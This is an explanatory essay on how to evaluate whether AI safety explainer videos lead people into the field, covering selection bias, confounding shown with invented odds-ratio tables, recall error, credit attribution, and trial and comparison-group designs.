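Comparisons within one survey are safer than comparisons between surveys, because everyone got the same question. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 results, question wording and recruitment do not obviously explain the large gap between Yudkowsky's writing and any video channel. Timing might explain some of it, since Yudkowsky started writing more than ten years before Miles started making videos.

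### People who never entered the field

Selection on success, the bias that comes from asking only people who entered a field, also affects research on how people become scientists. In *Scientists Reflect on Why They Chose to Study Science*, Venville, Rennie and colleagues (2013) surveyed 726 scientists in Australia and New Zealand, who mainly said they chose science because they were interested in it and good at it. Many people who chose other careers, such as accounting, were probably also interested in science and good at it, but the survey did not include them.

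Venville and colleagues chose this approach because earlier research on students who disliked science had shown little about how to change their minds. They also describe a study by Schoon that followed 7,649 British students. Only 6% of the teenagers who wanted to be scientists became scientists, but 37% of those who became scientists had wanted to as teenagers. A survey of scientists alone could have found the second figure but not the first. Wanting to be a scientist as a teenager still helped to predict who would become one.

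Surveying only people who entered the field will usually make a popular explainer video look more effective than it is. If most computer science students have seen a film about AI, most AI safety researchers with computer science degrees will have seen it too, even if it changed nobody's plans. But the bias can also hide an effective video that few people have seen. Suppose a video reaches one suitable person in a thousand and makes each viewer ten times as likely to enter the field. Only about 1% of entrants would have seen it, and a survey of 125 researchers could easily include none of them.

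### An invented comparison

A funder who wanted to know whether viewers were more likely to enter the field could compare entrants with similar people who did not enter. In an invented example, 30 of 100 people who entered AI safety had watched explainers beforehand, as had 30 of 100 people of the same age with the same degrees who did not enter.

The odds of having watched are the number who watched divided by the number who did not. Dividing the entrants' odds by the other group's odds gives the odds ratio:

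(30 ÷ 70) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) = 1

An odds ratio of 1 means that watching was no more common among entrants than among the others. Knowing that 30% of entrants had watched would have told the funder nothing about whether the videos worked. Now suppose that only five of the 100 non-entrants had watched:

(30 ÷ 70) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) ≈ 8.1

That looks like strong evidence for the videos. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would leave a plausible range of about 3 to 22, so some association would be hard to doubt. But people who already find AI interesting are more likely to watch videos about it and more likely to work on it. The same invented numbers could break down like this:

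| Before watching any explainer | Entered the field | Did not enter |
|---|---|---|
| Already interested in AI | 90 people, 30 watched | 15 people, 5 watched |
| Not interested | 10 people, none watched | 85 people, none watched |
| Everyone | 100 people, 30 watched | 100 people, 5 watched |

Among those already interested, a third of each group had watched, so the odds ratio is 1. Nobody else had watched. The overall odds ratio of 8.1 is entirely due to entrants being six times as likely to have already been interested.

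A researcher could correct for this by comparing only people with the same earlier interest, but would have to measure that interest before their first explainer. If Nadia's interest at 18 came from the essay she read on Wait But Why at school, counting it as earlier interest would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to find. The survey should also leave out videos that people watched after they got the job, since someone who works on AI safety has more reason than an accountant to follow Miles. Including those videos would raise the odds ratio.

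### What people forget

Even a survey with the right comparison group relies on people remembering what they watched. In *Long-Term Recall Error in Retrospective Family Surveys*, Fallesen, Loft and colleagues (2026) used Denmark's national population register to check when Danes aged 18 to 49 said they had lived with a partner. The survey and register disagreed for 8% of people even about their current situation, which respondents could hardly have forgotten. The disagreement grew by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points for each year further back, so it would reach 13% or 14% for an event ten years earlier.

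Living with someone is much easier to remember than watching a video. Fallesen and colleagues therefore expect error to grow at least this fast for less memorable events. Some of their respondents may have chosen not to mention an old relationship, which is less likely with a YouTube channel. Forgetting should mostly make the role of videos look smaller than it was.

People can also remember an argument and forget where they heard it. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, showed students 80 statements about products, each labelled as coming from an advertisement or an independent testing institute. After about ten minutes of memorising digits, the students had largely forgotten the labels. They tended to guess from plausibility, attributing the less believable statements to advertising.

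Someone who remembers hearing that an AI might resist being switched off could guess where they heard it based on which source seems plausible. An alignment researcher might credit a paper or *Superintelligence*, because researchers seem likely to get their ideas there. Someone who reached the survey through Miles might credit him. *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment* lists conditions that make such mistakes more likely, including similar sources, repeated experience and a long delay. All three apply to a person who has watched several channels make the same case over five years.

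People also misremember dates. According to *The Passage of Years*, they tend to place distant events too close to the present and recent events too far back. A student who saw a video in 2016 and joined a reading group in 2019 might date the video to 2020 and name the group as the first contact. Someone who watched a film ten months ago might think it was more than a year ago and leave it out when asked about the past year. Both errors would make video look less important, though misdating other sources could have the opposite effect.

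Asking people how much they have watched would not help much. A meta-analysis cited in *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* found that fewer than 10% of people's estimates of their screen time came within 5% of what their devices recorded.

Fallesen and colleagues suggest checking a small random sample of answers against records and using the result to correct the rest. YouTube keeps a watch history for many account holders, so a surveyor could ask 50 randomly chosen respondents to look up when they first watched Miles. People who have deleted their history or changed accounts would be missing, but even 30 usable records would show whether respondents tend to forget videos or to remember watching them earlier than they did.

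### Several influences and one answer

Perfect memory would not settle how to divide the credit. Leaf's two counts show which sources lose when each person can have only one:

| Source | One source per person | Every source mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Trivial, a programme for teenagers | 7 | 8 |
| YouTube or TED talk | 3 | 8 |
| Friend | 3 | 13 |
| Search or independent research | 1 | 8 |

Non-Trivial hardly changes, while videos, friends and searches rise much more. Many of these teenagers probably heard a term from a friend, looked it up and watched something about it. If a survey allows only one answer, a named programme will tend to get the credit for an interest that the video or the friend helped to start.

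When several influences share the credit, videos can also get too much of it, because one striking film is easier to recall than years of forum posts. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the other influences were a person, an organisation or a lot of reading.

Adam Maltese, who studies how people become interested in science, faced the same difficulty. He and his colleagues began interviews with scientists and graduate students by asking how each person first became interested, because it seemed an easy way to start the conversation. Maltese and Tai's *Eyeballs in the Fridge* (2009) reviewed 116 of these interviews and found that 65% of participants dated their interest to before middle school. For a middle-aged physicist, that meant recalling events from decades earlier.

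In *What is STEM Interest?*, a 2018 interview, Maltese acknowledged that adults' memories may be hazy, and said that children lack perspective and may give too much weight to small recent events. In later surveys, people credited a range of activities, including books, museums, video games and playing outside, and no single one stood out. Maltese came to think that most experiences have a small influence, and that an activity is successful if it keeps the possibility of a scientific career open for longer. If explainers work the same way, asking which video caused a career will often produce an answer that is too simple.

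Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* tries to turn a partial influence into a number. Staff rated each participant's expected contribution before and after a six-month course, then multiplied the change by the share they thought the course had caused. In their example, a participant called Alice rises from 2 to 10, and the course gets 10% of the credit:

(10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8

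This is better than giving the course all 8 points, but the 10% is a guess by Alice and the staff.

### Random invitations

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because chance decides who gets the offer, so earlier interest should be about equal in both groups. Animal Advocacy Careers ran two such trials, described in *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*. In one, 68 of 134 applicants received an invitation to a careers call. In the other, 161 of 321 applicants received a place on an online course. The rest got an apology. Six months later, everyone received the same questions about their career plans, attitudes and behaviour.

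Animal Advocacy Careers compared everyone it had invited to its course, including people who never started, with everyone it had turned away. This matters because only 42 of the 161 finished the course, and they were probably the keenest. A trial of a film should likewise include every student invited to watch, because counting only those who watched to the end would again compare interested people with everyone else.

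Animal Advocacy Careers saw tentative signs that both services worked. However, more of the people it had turned away failed to answer the second survey, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data by other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked participants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoided relying on who answered the survey or whether they wanted to please the organisers. Those results looked promising too, but they covered only the first 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which was early for many of them to have changed jobs.

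A university could invite a random half of its new computer science students to watch an explainer, but so few people enter AI safety that the trial would have to be very large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 uninvited students would enter the field, compared with 1.4 in 1,000 invited students. The trial would need nearly 120,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the invitation instead raised applications to an introductory course from 2% to 3%, about 3,800 in each group would be enough. A funder would then know whether the film produced applicants but would still have to estimate how many of them later got jobs.

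### Comparison groups without random choice

Rejected applicants are a cheaper comparison group. Impact Academy surveyed the 30 best applicants it had turned down, offering a $20 gift card, and 14 replied. Of those who took the course, 92% said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, compared with 71% of the rejected applicants who replied. The gap of 21 percentage points could come from how the organisers chose participants or from who replied.

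Comparing accepted and rejected applicants cannot show whether videos make people apply, because everyone in both groups applied. A researcher would need a comparison group of people with similar backgrounds who never became interested, and school classes are one place to find them. Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), for example, ran workshops in schools and then invited interested students to further sessions. A researcher who surveyed the whole class first could later compare the students who came back with those who did not.

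Comparison groups can differ in unexpected ways. In *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed attendees and non-attendees of a 2023 effective altruism conference in Australia, both before the event and six months later. At the start, attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh therefore compared how much each group had changed. Of 20 measures, only the change in donations differed significantly between the groups, because donations had fallen steeply among non-attendees.

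The fall in reported donations between the two surveys probably occurred because the question covered only the past six months. In the first survey, that period included the end of the Australian tax year in June, when some people make their one large gift. In the second, it did not. A question about videos watched "in the past six months" could show a similar fall if a popular film came out just before the first survey.

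The lack of any other significant change is weak evidence against small effects, because only 78 people completed both surveys. A commenter on *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* calculated that the study had about a 23% chance of detecting effects of the size it seemed to have observed, and suggested around 200 people in each group. Fodor and Tidmarsh add that if a conference changes the careers of only a few attendees, a survey that reaches 15% of attendees may miss nearly all of those few. The problem would be worse for a video, because a smaller share of viewers is likely to change career.

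### Release dates and intake forms

80,000 Hours could also count daily applications for advice in the month before and the month after each AI in Context film's release, and compare them with the same weeks in other years. A sudden rise on the day of release would be fairly convincing evidence that the film had an effect, if no newsletter, deadline or major AI story coincided with it. It would be impossible to separate a film's contribution to a slow rise over two years from the effects of everything else that happened in AI in that time.

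80,000 Hours could strengthen this evidence by promoting a new film at 20 universities chosen at random from a list of 40, then comparing applications from the two groups. Students at the other 20 could still find the film on YouTube, so the difference would measure the effect of the promotion and would probably understate the film's effect.

Intake forms can't provide a comparison group, but they can ask while memories are fresh and keep the stages apart. An introductory course could ask every applicant:

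- Where did you first come across the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous?
- What, if anything, made you take it seriously?
- What made you consider working on it?
- How did you hear about this course?

Applicants should answer in their own words before they see a list. They may find it easier to say what they were studying at the time than to name the year. Courses could keep the answers and check two or three years later who had found work in the field. They could also publish both of Leaf's counts, so that a source many people mention second still appears in the results.
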